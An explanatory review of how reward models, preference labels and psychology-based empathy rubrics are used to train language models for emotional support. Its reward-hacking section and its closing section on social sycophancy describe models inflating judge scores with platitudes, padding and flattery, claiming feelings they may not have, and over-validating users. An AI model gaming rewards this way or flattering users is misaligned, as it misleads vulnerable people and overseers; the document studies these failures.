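# Reward Models for Emotional Support, and Whether Psychology-Grounded Signals Improve Empathy

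## How a language model is trained on scores for emotional support

A reward model scores a language model's replies, and training adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. For general assistants, the score represents something like helpfulness. Researchers have since applied the method to emotional support conversations, in which one person (the seeker) describes distress and another person or a model (the supporter) tries to ease it. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 13 percent of US adolescents and young adults, and 22 percent of those aged 18 to 21, had used a language model for mental health advice. Researchers disagree about where the score should come from, especially whether criteria from psychology make a model more empathetic than the ordinary preference labels used to train general assistants.

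*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difficulty. Emily, 32, is at home with her baby. She writes that the baby is sleeping and the house is peaceful and quiet. One reply expresses happiness that she is having such a peaceful moment, says that a little quiet makes everything more manageable, adds "I'm here" and wishes her many more such moments. Another says that breathing freely while the baby finally sleeps can feel both peaceful and a little bittersweet, and suggests that she use the moment for something small that makes her feel good.

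The first reply is templated, with warm phrases that would fit almost anyone who reported a pleasant afternoon. The second fits a tired parent. Emily does turn out to be exhausted in the example, but her message never says so, which makes the second reply partly a lucky guess. If she had simply been content, "bittersweet" might have annoyed her. A training system can't ask Emily, so it needs a procedure that turns the difference between the two replies into a number, or a way to train without one.

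### Copying good replies

Supervised fine-tuning does not use scores. Developers collect conversations whose replies they consider good and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next word of those replies. The procedure does not distinguish better replies from worse ones, so if the templated reply to Emily is in the collection, it counts as much as the specific one.

Imitation also passes on the habits of whoever wrote the text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on replies that crowdworkers had written to one another about emotional situations. They tested it on version 3 of EQ-Bench, where another language model grades emotional intelligence from 0 to 100. The score fell from 60.1 to 38.2. Fine-tuning on replies from GPT-4o-mini instead gave a score of 58.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to scarce and noisy data.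 Short replies are probably another cause, since the crowdworkers' turns averaged about 15 words, which leaves little room for the depth of insight being graded. The result shows why researchers wanted a training signal that can rank replies, though it is poor evidence that people are bad at empathy.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The ranking comes from preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same message, one labeled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsyCoPref, a set of about 36,000 pairs, using a method that is now common. They gathered 26,483 messages from people describing problems, drew four models from a pool of twenty to reply to each message, and had GPT-4o grade every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles. They paired two replies only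 if their average grades differed by at least one point.

To turn pairs into a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, r, for a message and a reply. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, converts two such numbers into a probability that the chosen reply is the better one:

P = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

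The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the specific reply to Emily 2.0 and the templated one 1.0. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the templated reply scored one point higher instead, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the specific reply scored three points higher, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. Each training step pushes the gap in proportion to one minus the probability, so pairs the model ranks wrongly affect training the most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

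The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1, so a score from such a model has no zero point, and it would be a mistake to read it as an amount of empathy. The formula also doesn't account for why the chosen reply was better. If the chosen replies in a dataset are mostly longer or warmer than the rejected ones, a reward model can lower its loss by counting words or endearments.

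### How the score reaches the policy

The policy is the language model being trained, not the model that scores it. Two training methods dominate work on emotional support, and they use scores quite differently.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It needs a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the reference. The score of a reply is then how much likelier the reply has become since the start:

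score(reply) = β × log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference )

This score goes into the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so every gap is zero and every loss is 0.69. Zhang, Eack and Chen set the constant β to 0.1. With that value, the policy reaches a gap of 1 on Emily's pair once it has made the specific reply about 150 times more likely than before and the templated one about 150 times less likely. Over a reply of a hundred words, each change is roughly 5 percent per word.

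DPO is stable and takes little compute. But the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so after a while the policy is learning from replies it would no longer write. Zhang, Eack and Chen therefore also tried an iterated version, in which the policy writes eight replies to a message, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new pair.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses new replies that the policy writes throughout training, and it needs a scorer but no pairs of replies. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, by Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), the policy writes several replies at one point in a conversation, and a scorer marks them all by the same standard. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A reply that scores 0.8 becomes more likely if the group averages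 0.6, and less likely if it averages 0.9. If every reply in the group gets the same score, such as 4 out of 5, the policy learns nothing from that message. This matters a good deal for empathy, because graders often use coarse scales.

### Judges with rubrics

The scorer in GRPO can be a reward model trained on pairs or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade replies, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. An LLM judge doesn't need pairs. Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini grade replies on a 5-point scale, and one of their rubrics lists formulas such as "I know how you feel" as signs of a weak reply, which directly discourages templates. A psychologist can read a rubric and change any line they disagree with, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from thousands of labels and nobody can read them afterwards.

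An LLM judge may not apply the rubric as a person would. *ESC-Judge* compares support models using the psychologist Clara Hill's stages of counselling, and its LLM judge matched annotators with doctoral-level training in 85 percent of comparisons on exploring the problem and 83 percent on insight. That is decent agreement, but the annotators read the conversations without taking part in them.

### Reward hacking

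Training raises the score, whatever it measures. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. If a judge gives credit for naming the seeker's emotion, a policy will learn to name an emotion in every reply, even when the seeker has only asked for a phone number.

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showy language can inflate the scores that different scorers give. The experiment replaced each of 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or heavy psychological jargon, which a sound scorer should mark down. Without a rubric, the judge's score rose by 1.65 points on average and fell in only about a quarter of cases. With a rubric, the score fell in 86 percent of cases. (The paper describes the no-rubric variant inconsistently. Its table calls it a direct LLM judge, but its text attributes the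 same figures to a score for strength of effect alone.) The experiment did not train a policy, so it only shows a weakness that reward hacking could exploit.

Longer replies can also raise a model's score. Zhang, Eack and Chen had GPT-4o compare replies from their DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter model with its own. Their model won 72.9 percent of the time with no length limit, and 49.3 percent when the prompt held it to a similar length. The first figure alone would make the model look well ahead of GPT-4o, though the two were about level at similar length. Training had clearly taught the model something besides length, since the untrained model won only 18.5 percent of the time under the same limit.

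To defend against repetition, flattery and padding, Wang and colleagues add a further grade, from a bystander's standpoint, that penalizes them. A bystander grade of 0.6 out of 1 lowers the reward by 0.2. However, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, gives this grade and all the others, so if it fails to detect flattery in one role, it may well fail to detect it in the other.

### Why mathematics is easier to score

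A mathematics problem can come with an answer key. A short program compares the policy's final answer with the key, and a wrong answer gets no credit, however confident it sounds. Huang and colleagues call empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable" because it has no such key. Many different replies to Emily would be good, some of them would contradict each other, and a reply that soothes her today may not address the underlying problem.

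The seeker knows whether a reply helped, which is why Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, a post from one of the companies behind that benchmark, describes emotional intelligence as "private knowledge." But the seeker rarely does the labeling, and a better rubric would not fix that. Huang and colleagues started from conversations with real users, which is more than most have done. They then had several models write new replies at a chosen point and asked human annotators to pick the better ones. The users never received those replies, so the labels could not reflect whether the users felt helped by them.

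Lubrano and colleagues had eleven people hold 200 conversations with language models and, at each turn, rank three possible replies to what they had just said. Eleven models then tried to predict the rankings. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 64.6 percent of the pairwise choices right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the rankings from five of the models were, on average, negatively correlated with the participants' own. The sample is tiny, the topics included hobbies as well as money and politics, and one of the three replies was always a draft by the participant, which must have influenced the rankings. Still, 65 percent is far below the 85 percent agreement with outside experts that *ESC-Judge* reports. Language models may be better at predicting what a trained observer will approve of than what the person in the conversation wanted.

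### The main datasets and benchmarks

A handful of names recur throughout this literature, and the useful thing to know about each is who or what does the scoring.

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 short conversations between crowdworkers. Each conversation is about a situation that goes with one of 32 emotions, such as pride or joy. To compare models, Rashkin and colleagues had other crowdworkers rate the models' replies for empathy, relevance and fluency.

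*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, which contains 1,053 longer conversations, about 30 messages each, between seekers and crowdworkers who had passed a course in support skills. (Some later papers, such as *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025), give the size as 1,300.) The seekers rated the supporter after every two of the supporter's messages, and reported the intensity of their emotion before and after the conversation. It fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a 5-point scale. That drop somewhat overstates how much the supporters helped, because Liu and colleagues used improvement as one of their criteria for keeping a conversation. Half of the seekers' ratings were the top mark, so the ratings do little to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

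In EQ-Bench3, a model role-plays situations such as a family conflict and analyses transcripts. One LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, either grades the results by a rubric or compares two models directly to produce a ranking. EQ-Bench lists the reliance on a single judge as a limitation.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SentientBench, which has 100 scenarios with a simulated seeker, a language model that plays a person in distress. The seeker updates a number for its emotion after each reply it receives, and the final number is the score.

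EMPA also uses a simulated seeker, in 30 mostly hard scenarios, but uses a separate LLM as the judge. The judge records progress or setbacks in the seeker's state, citing evidence from the text, and a fixed formula converts these records into a score.

### Domain data, expert labels and theory-based labels

Papers often describe a dataset or reward as "psychological" or "professional" for one of three reasons. The conversations may be about emotional support, experts may have judged the replies, or the criteria for judging may come from a theory of empathy (a psychological account of what it means to understand another person). Any of these can be true without the others.

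| | Where the messages and replies come from | Where the standard comes from | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues' EmpatheticDialogues | Crowdworkers | Questions on empathy, relevance and fluency | Other crowdworkers, rating models |
| Liu and colleagues' ESConv | Seekers and trained crowdworkers | The seekers' own sense of being helped | The seekers |
| Zhang and colleagues' PsyCoPref | Existing collections of messages; replies from 20 models | Principles written with experts in social work and psychiatry | GPT-4o |
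| Wang and colleagues' PERM | Situations from EmpatheticDialogues; replies from the policy | A theory of empathy from 1981 | GPT-4o-mini |

ESConv is the dataset that people most often mistake for expert data, because its supporters labelled their own messages with strategies adapted from Hill's counselling model, such as questioning or reflecting feelings. Those labels record which strategy a supporter used, not whether a counsellor would have approved. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which compares real and synthetic counselling conversations, points out that self-disclosure is common in peer support, while professional norms discourage it. In ESConv it makes up 9.4 percent of the supporters' messages. A policy that imitates them will learn to talk about itself, and a counsellor might well mark it down for that.

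The word "expert" fits PsyCoPref better, although GPT-4o applied the principles that experts helped write. Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 and 170 of them, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the pairs in the set, but they were easier to judge because the one-point rule had already removed the close calls.

PERM takes its situations from crowdworkers, its criteria from a theory and its grades from a language model, and uses no expert labels. If a reward like this beats a general reward model, the improvement may come from the theory, the choice of training messages or the particular model that did the grading. To show that the theory caused the improvement, an experiment has to hold the other two fixed.

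## Psychological accounts of empathy and how they become labels

Reward designers draw on several accounts of empathy, including the 1981 theory behind PERM's grades. To use an account in training, they have to turn it into a question that someone can answer about a particular reply. "Was the supporter empathetic?" is so vague that two people will often answer it differently. "Did the supporter ask about the seeker's feelings?" gets more consistent answers, but a supporter who asks clumsily can still get credit.

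### Rogers and the seeker's point of view

Carl Rogers, the psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, wrote in 1957 that empathy means sensing a client's private world "as if it were your own" without losing the "as if". The therapist takes the client's point of view without starting to panic with the client. Rogers placed little value on sympathy. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues' *Empathy* (2011), a review of research on therapists, cites an estimate that at least 70 percent of his responses addressed the meaning of what a client had said, not the feeling, even though people usually call his technique "reflection of feeling".

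Their clinical example is Mark, a 30-year-old waiter who wants to be an actor. He tells his therapist that he feels anxious all the time and worries that he is falling apart. She answers that it is "kind of like you don't even know yourself anymore". He says yes, that's it, and goes on to describe feeling lost. Instead of reassuring or advising him, the therapist has made a guess that goes slightly beyond his words and that he was free to reject. For Rogers, a good reply makes such a guess, so warm phrases that would fit anybody are not enough.

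In the 1960s Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff developed a rating scale for empathy. Raters listened to a few minutes of recorded therapy and judged whether the therapist's response detracted from what the client had expressed, was interchangeable with it or added to it. The scale would work quite well on language models, since a reply that only rewords the seeker's message would score in the middle. High scores are harder to assign because the rater must decide whether the added meaning was correct. The client would know, but a rater can only infer it from the client's reaction on the recording.

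### Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle

Godfrey Barrett-Lennard (1981) divides empathy into three steps that can fail separately. The supporter takes in the seeker's experience (resonation), the supporter conveys that understanding (expression), and the seeker does or doesn't feel understood (reception). Expression seems to fail often. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it.

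On this account, a good reply must rest on a correct understanding of the seeker (resonation), show that understanding (expression) and convey it to the seeker (reception). An annotator would need to judge all three steps, but the supporter knows most about resonation, the seeker knows most about reception, and an outside observer sees only expression. Wang and colleagues address part of this problem by having the policy write an analysis of the seeker's state before it replies, and grading that analysis as resonation.

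Barrett-Lennard called empathy a cycle because the seeker's reaction gives the supporter something new to respond to. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) describes a transcript in which the cycle goes wrong. A therapist guesses at why a client, Paula, feels like a failure. Paula is silent, sighs, waits almost nine seconds more and says no. A therapist who noticed the sigh could have withdrawn the guess. A label on the therapist's sentence alone would leave out Paula's reaction and any chance to repair the mistake.

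### Cognitive, affective and motivational empathy

Other psychologists have treated empathy as a trait that varies between people. In 1980, Mark Davis separated a cognitive side, understanding another person's viewpoint, from an affective side, responding emotionally to what the other person feels. Jamil Zaki and others have since given more attention to motivation, the wish to help. A reply can therefore name the right emotion and still be poor, because the supporter has misunderstood the reason for it or made no attempt to help.

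Researchers usually measure empathy as a trait by asking people about themselves, for example whether they find it hard to see things from someone else's point of view. A language model will answer such a question, but nobody knows what its answer would measure. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the affective, cognitive and motivational parts of empathy into seven statements about behavior that users can observe, with the users themselves as annotators. Affective understanding means that the agent showed it recognized the user's feelings, and cognitive understanding means that it grasped the user's perspective and goals. The other five statements cover the motivational part: responding appropriately, showing concern, showing interest, taking account of the user's circumstances and remembering earlier exchanges.

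### Counselling skills, comforting messages and matching

In Clara Hill's helping skills model, the counsellor first helps the client explore the problem, then works toward insight, and only then toward action. Hill separates reflections of feeling, which name or rephrase an emotion, from restatements, which paraphrase what the client said. Marking which skill a sentence uses is much easier for an annotator than judging how deeply the supporter understands the client. When Liu and colleagues adapted the model for ESConv, they replaced the insight stage with comforting, because reinterpreting a stranger's feelings is risky for supporters with little experience.

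Hill's order implies that even sound advice is a poor reply if it comes too early. In Suh and colleagues' study, one participant told an agent that a boss was affecting them badly and rated its answer "very poor" for "jumping to solutions right away".

Research on person-centered messages, which Brant Burleson did much to develop, grades comforting by how fully a message recognizes the other person's feelings. The lowest messages deny or criticize the feelings. Those in the middle offer sympathy, distraction or generic comfort. The highest explicitly acknowledge the feelings and help the person put them into words. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) cites studies in which most people, asked to write something comforting, produced messages in the middle range. The paper suggests that people who can't write the highest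 kind may not recognize it either. If so, preference labels from ordinary raters may not reliably favor the more empathic messages.

Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed that practical help suits problems a person can control, while emotional support suits those they can't. If so, an annotator would have to establish what the seeker needs before grading the reply. Suh and colleagues asked participants before each conversation how much empathy they wanted, on a scale from 1 to 3. People with a personal issue asked for about 0.7 points more than people who wanted help with writing or information. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to define a different target pattern of empathy for each of four groups of tasks. Matching empathy to the task is sensible, but the evidence for it here is thin, because two of the researchers wrote the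 target patterns themselves, and in the original analysis the amount of empathy participants wanted did not significantly predict how empathetic they then found the agent.

### EPITOME, a complete scheme

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a scale for rating empathy in short written replies on peer-support sites. The team developed it with clinical psychologists by combining older scales, most of them made for face-to-face therapy. An annotator scores each reply on three mechanisms, giving 0 for no communication of that mechanism, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The examples all answer someone who has written that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

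| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: the supporter's own warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of what the seeker feels or is going through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: an attempt to learn what the seeker has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

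A strong reply differs from a weak one mostly in being more specific. A reply that contains only advice or only facts scores 0 on everything. Adding the marks gives a total out of 6.

Eight freelancers applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and highlighted the words that justified each mark. Each had up to an hour of training by phone and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), averaged 0.69. Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it over 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6.

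Seekers on TalkLife could "like" a reply. Replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations tended to get more likes. Replies with strong explorations got 44 percent fewer likes than replies with none, but 47 percent more answers. These are only correlations, and perhaps people answer a question instead of liking it. Even so, a developer who used likes as the reward would probably teach a model to stop asking questions.

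EPITOME also has weaknesses as a reward. Sharma and colleagues count "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified" as a strong interpretation. That is reasonable for a peer who does have them, but a language model could get the same 2 points by making it up. Feedback from the classifier also raised three volunteers' average score from 0.8 to 3.0. One original reply simply advised the seeker to try meditation. The rewritten version asks, among other things, whether the seeker has considered trying meditation, and Sharma and colleagues present this as a gain in exploration. The question gives much the same advice, and a policy trained on this reward would quickly learn to phrase advice as questions.

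### One reply under two schemes

Under EPITOME, a reply to the person about to have an anxiety attack would score 6 out of 6 if it used the three strong examples in a row: "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?"

An annotator using the empathy cycle would rate the reply lower. On resonation, the reply identifies the fear correctly, but the seeker had all but stated it. The loneliness is an unsupported guess, and nothing in the reply reflects that the attack is minutes away. Expression is better because the sentences are warm and clear, though the first one is about the supporter. Reception is uncertain, but someone with a pounding heart now has to answer a question about loneliness and might well feel no calmer.

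A contrasting reply is "Put both feet on the floor and breathe out slowly. I'll stay with you." EPITOME gives it no points for the instruction and perhaps 1 point for the concern in the second sentence. Under the cycle, it could easily rank above the other reply, because it responds to the urgency and gives the seeker something to do.

The disagreement arises because the schemes require different judgments from annotators. Annotators can check EPITOME labels against the text, but to label resonation and reception they have to imagine a stranger's state of mind. This makes the resonation and reception labels more relevant to empathy but also easier to get wrong.

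### Whose rating predicts improvement

Psychotherapy researchers have compared ratings of therapists' empathy with how their clients eventually fared. In 2011, Elliott and colleagues pooled 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between the two, which means empathy accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in outcome. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the analysis with 82 samples and 6,138 clients and reported a correlation of 0.28, which is moderate by the standards of the field. In the 2011 analysis, empathy predicted outcome about as well as the working alliance between client and therapist did, or slightly better.

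The 2011 analysis also separated the results by who rated empathy. Clients' ratings correlated with outcome at 0.32, observers' at 0.25 and therapists' at 0.20. A fourth measure, empathic accuracy, tests whether therapists can predict how clients will describe themselves, usually on a questionnaire. Its correlation with outcome was 0.08, which was not significant, but this was based on only five results.

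These numbers give weaker support than they appear to for basing a reward on clients' ratings of empathy. The difference between how well clients' and observers' ratings predicted outcome was not significant. Clients often rate both empathy and outcome, so generally contented clients raise the correlation, which was somewhat stronger when the outcome was a global measure such as satisfaction. Clients who are getting better may also come to think more kindly of their therapist. Clients also don't separate empathy cleanly from other virtues. In an early review that Elliott and colleagues cite, empathy correlated 0.62 with the therapist's genuineness. Observers' ratings predicted outcome reasonably well, which is encouraging for reward designers, who rarely have access to the client.

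The 2023 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues covered a behavior that is easier to label, the empathic reflection, in which a therapist feeds back an understanding of what the client has said. Across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, the correlation between therapists' use of these reflections and their results was 0.02. It was near zero for the client's next remark, the end of the session and the end of therapy, and complex reflections did no better than simple ones. None of the studies measured how well the therapists reflected, and many concerned only motivational interviewing for substance misuse.

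Therapy outcomes are moderately related to how empathetic a therapist seems, but have no detectable relationship with how often the therapist performs behaviors recognized as empathetic. This may be the most useful result in the psychotherapy literature for reward design, because a rubric that gives a point for each paraphrase or named feeling measures how often those behaviors occur.

### How reliably people and models apply the labels

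In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Kumar and colleagues compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 21 questions about 200 conversations. The questions came from EPITOME, the EmpatheticDialogues ratings, a scheme called Perceived Empathy, and the researchers' own Lend an Ear framework. Lend an Ear is built on conversations in which people spent four minutes supporting a partner with a workplace problem. Three of its questions cover what a supporter should do (validate emotions, encourage elaboration, demonstrate understanding), and three cover what to avoid (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, dismissing emotions).

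They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which being two points apart counts four times as much as being one point apart:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and that rating. Agreement differed greatly from question to question.

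| Question | Experts with one another | Model with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Lend an Ear: validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Lend an Ear: encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Lend an Ear: demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
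| Lend an Ear: advice giving | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Lend an Ear: self-oriented | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Lend an Ear: dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agree about questions and advice, which anyone can point to in the text. They agree much less about whether the supporter showed understanding, the part of empathy Rogers cared about most. The comparison between the model and the experts favors the model, which appears to beat them on several rows. Each expert's scores are compared with those of one other expert, who has quirks of their own, whereas the model's scores are compared with the median of all three experts, where the quirks partly cancel out. The model's prompt also included three examples that experts had scored.

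Northwestern University's news release, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as almost as good as human experts. That is fair for most of the table, but not for dismissing emotions, where the model's agreement was 0.17. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts still reached 0.49. This is a serious gap in a judge used for reward, because a policy could become dismissive without losing any reward.

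The experts' 0.29 on interpretations is also well below the 0.69 that Sharma and colleagues reported for EPITOME as a whole. The two figures are different statistics, but the annotators were also prepared differently. Sharma's freelancers had trained on the scheme together, while Kumar's experts, three communication scholars who co-wrote the paper, had only a brief overview. Some of the agreement in any labeled dataset probably comes from annotators learning the same conventions.

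Crowdworkers were more generous than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, one supporter said that we all wish things were different. The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the seeker's particular trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers who explained their ratings, one agreed with the experts, and the others said the remark validated emotions, encouraged elaboration and demonstrated understanding.

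Finer distinctions don't always add information. Perceived Empathy has separate questions about whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, but the experts' answers overlapped so much that Kumar and colleagues call many of the questions redundant. A reward that averages six such scores therefore contains little more information than one of them.

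Researchers have since used Lend an Ear for single replies as well as whole conversations. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, adapted it with a different model as judge and reported agreement of 0.58. They also used a separate set of ten labels for empathy tactics.

### What users report

Agreement with experts is useful only if experts are the right people to copy, and a result from Kumar and colleagues raises doubt about that. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, they also had ratings from the seekers, the people who had shared their problems. Crowdworkers agreed with seekers at 0.33 and experts at 0.11. The researchers suspect that seekers and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would produce agreement without shared insight. They may be right, but it is also possible that trained observers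 look for things that people in distress don't care much about.

SENSE-7 uses empathy ratings from the users themselves. Suh and colleagues had 109 employees of a large technology company bring their own tasks and troubles to one of four agents, all built on models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). After each of 695 conversations, the participants rated the empathy of every reply from very poor to very good, overall and on the seven statements, or marked it as not applicable. They considered empathy relevant to slightly under half of the replies.

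A single poor reply was associated with an overall rating about 0.66 of a point lower on the 5-point scale, while the length of replies made no significant difference. GPT-4 scored 0.35 higher with a prompt about the seven kinds of empathy than without it. As in Perceived Empathy, ratings on the statements correlated so closely that they behaved like a single scale. Only 8 percent of fully rated replies got a good mark on one statement and a poor mark on another.

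Participants sometimes had surprising reasons for their ratings. One saw the agent's disclaimer that its examples were simplified as a sign that it had considered the request from several perspectives. Another, heartbroken about suing a sister, got a standard message advising professional help and compared it to answering a cry for help with "I can't help you". An expert reading the transcript might have predicted the second reaction, but probably not the first.

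Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the users' ratings from 672 of the conversations. It chose the right level out of five 48.7 percent of the time. They call the results encouraging, but always guessing "very good" would have been right 46.7 percent of the time, since 314 of the conversations were in that band. The model's predictions did track the users' ratings, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

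Shayegani and colleagues nevertheless used the ratings as targets for reward models. One version is trained only to predict a user's rating. The task-specific versions are also trained to rank a deliberately empathetic rewrite above the original conversation and a deliberately cold one below it. The rewrites give these models more to learn from, but the training signal then mixes what users reported with what the researchers think empathy looks like.

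### Whether the theories fit a machine

All of these accounts describe empathy between people. Rogers's therapist senses a client's world, and Barrett-Lennard's supporter resonates with it before speaking. If a language model does neither, a resonation score measures only how closely its text resembles what a resonating person would write. The outcome research is also limited to human therapists.

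Kumar and colleagues reply that they deliberately judge empathic communication rather than empathy as a trait, so they look at whether the words could make someone feel understood. Suh and colleagues likewise say it doesn't matter whether an agent has any internal mechanism for resonating, as long as the user sees that it has read their feelings correctly. This is a good answer for expressed empathy, which observers have always judged from the outside, even in human therapists.

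This answer is weaker for reception, because how people take a message depends partly on who they believe sent it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who collected the Perceived Empathy data, found that AI replies can help people feel heard, but less so when labeled as AI. A judge given only the text would score a reply the same with or without the label.

Several schemes also reward statements about the supporter's inner life, though they are described as scoring only behavior. EPITOME gives its top mark for emotional reactions only to supporters who name what they feel, such as sadness. Suh and colleagues' sample replies for an AI agent include "I really care about your well-being" and "I'm genuinely curious". A policy trained on such criteria will learn to make these statements whether or not they are true. Lend an Ear mostly avoids this because a supporter can do well on all six of its questions without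 claiming to feel anything.

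## The case that ordinary preference labels reward generic comfort

Most psychology-grounded rewards are designed in response to the complaint that training on ordinary preference labels makes a model's replies comforting but generic. Preference labels may favor comfort, meaning warmth and reassurance, and they may separately favor generic replies over ones that fit the seeker. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

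### How a harmless reply wins

A labeler reads Emily's message about the quiet house and has to pick the better of two replies. The labeler can't ask her whether she wants company, advice or a moment's peace, and sees only a single exchange, so never learns how she would have answered. The one choice also has to cover accuracy, tone and usefulness together. It is therefore sensible to pick the reply least likely to be wrong, which favors "I'm here" over "bittersweet."

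Training then pools this choice with other people's. Suppose ten people label replies to Emily. Four imagine that she is exhausted, four that she is content and two that she is lonely. Each would most like a reply written for the Emily they have in mind, but would take the templated reply over one written for a different Emily. The templated reply then beats the reply for an exhausted Emily by six votes to four, the reply for a contented Emily by six to four, and the reply for a lonely Emily by eight to two. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives the templated reply a lead of

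gap = log(votes for the templated reply / votes for the other reply)

which comes to 0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. The templated reply gets the highest score of the four, although it is nobody's first choice.

Collecting more labels would not help, because ten thousand people who divided in the same proportions would produce the same gaps. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a paper on how varied models' outputs are, also notes that effects of this kind persist as preference data grows. But the result depends on how the labelers divide. If eight of the ten had guessed that Emily was exhausted, the reply for an exhausted Emily would have won easily. The argument therefore works best for vague messages like hers, and less well for specific ones, such as a message from someone who says their father died this morning and they don't know how to tell their sister.

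Labelers can easily see that a reply is long, fluent and kind, but it is hard for them to judge whether it fits a stranger. If they rely on length, fluency and kindness, a reward model will learn to reward them. Suppose labelers choose the longer reply in 60 percent of pairs, and length is the only difference the reward model can detect. By the same arithmetic as before, the model minimizes its loss by scoring the longer reply 0.41 higher, and the policy learns to write longer replies.

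### What preference data favor

The most direct evidence on comfort comes from Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. Their test, ELEPHANT, looks for five behaviors:

- emotional validation, which reassures without criticizing
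- moral endorsement, which tells users they were right when other people think they were wrong
- indirect language, which hedges and suggests
- indirect action, which offers ways of coping that leave the situation as it is
- accepting the user's framing of the problem

Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, eight models validated the user's emotions in 76 percent of replies on average, compared with 22 percent of human replies. Some of the models' wording was stock. "Might help" appeared in 18 percent of their replies, and in 37 percent of GPT-4o's.

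Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and dispreferred replies to 1,404 personal-advice queries from three preference datasets. The preferred replies had significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, so the labels rewarded a comforting manner. The two groups did not differ in indirect action (passive advice) or in accepting the user's framing, so there was no sign that the labels rewarded either.

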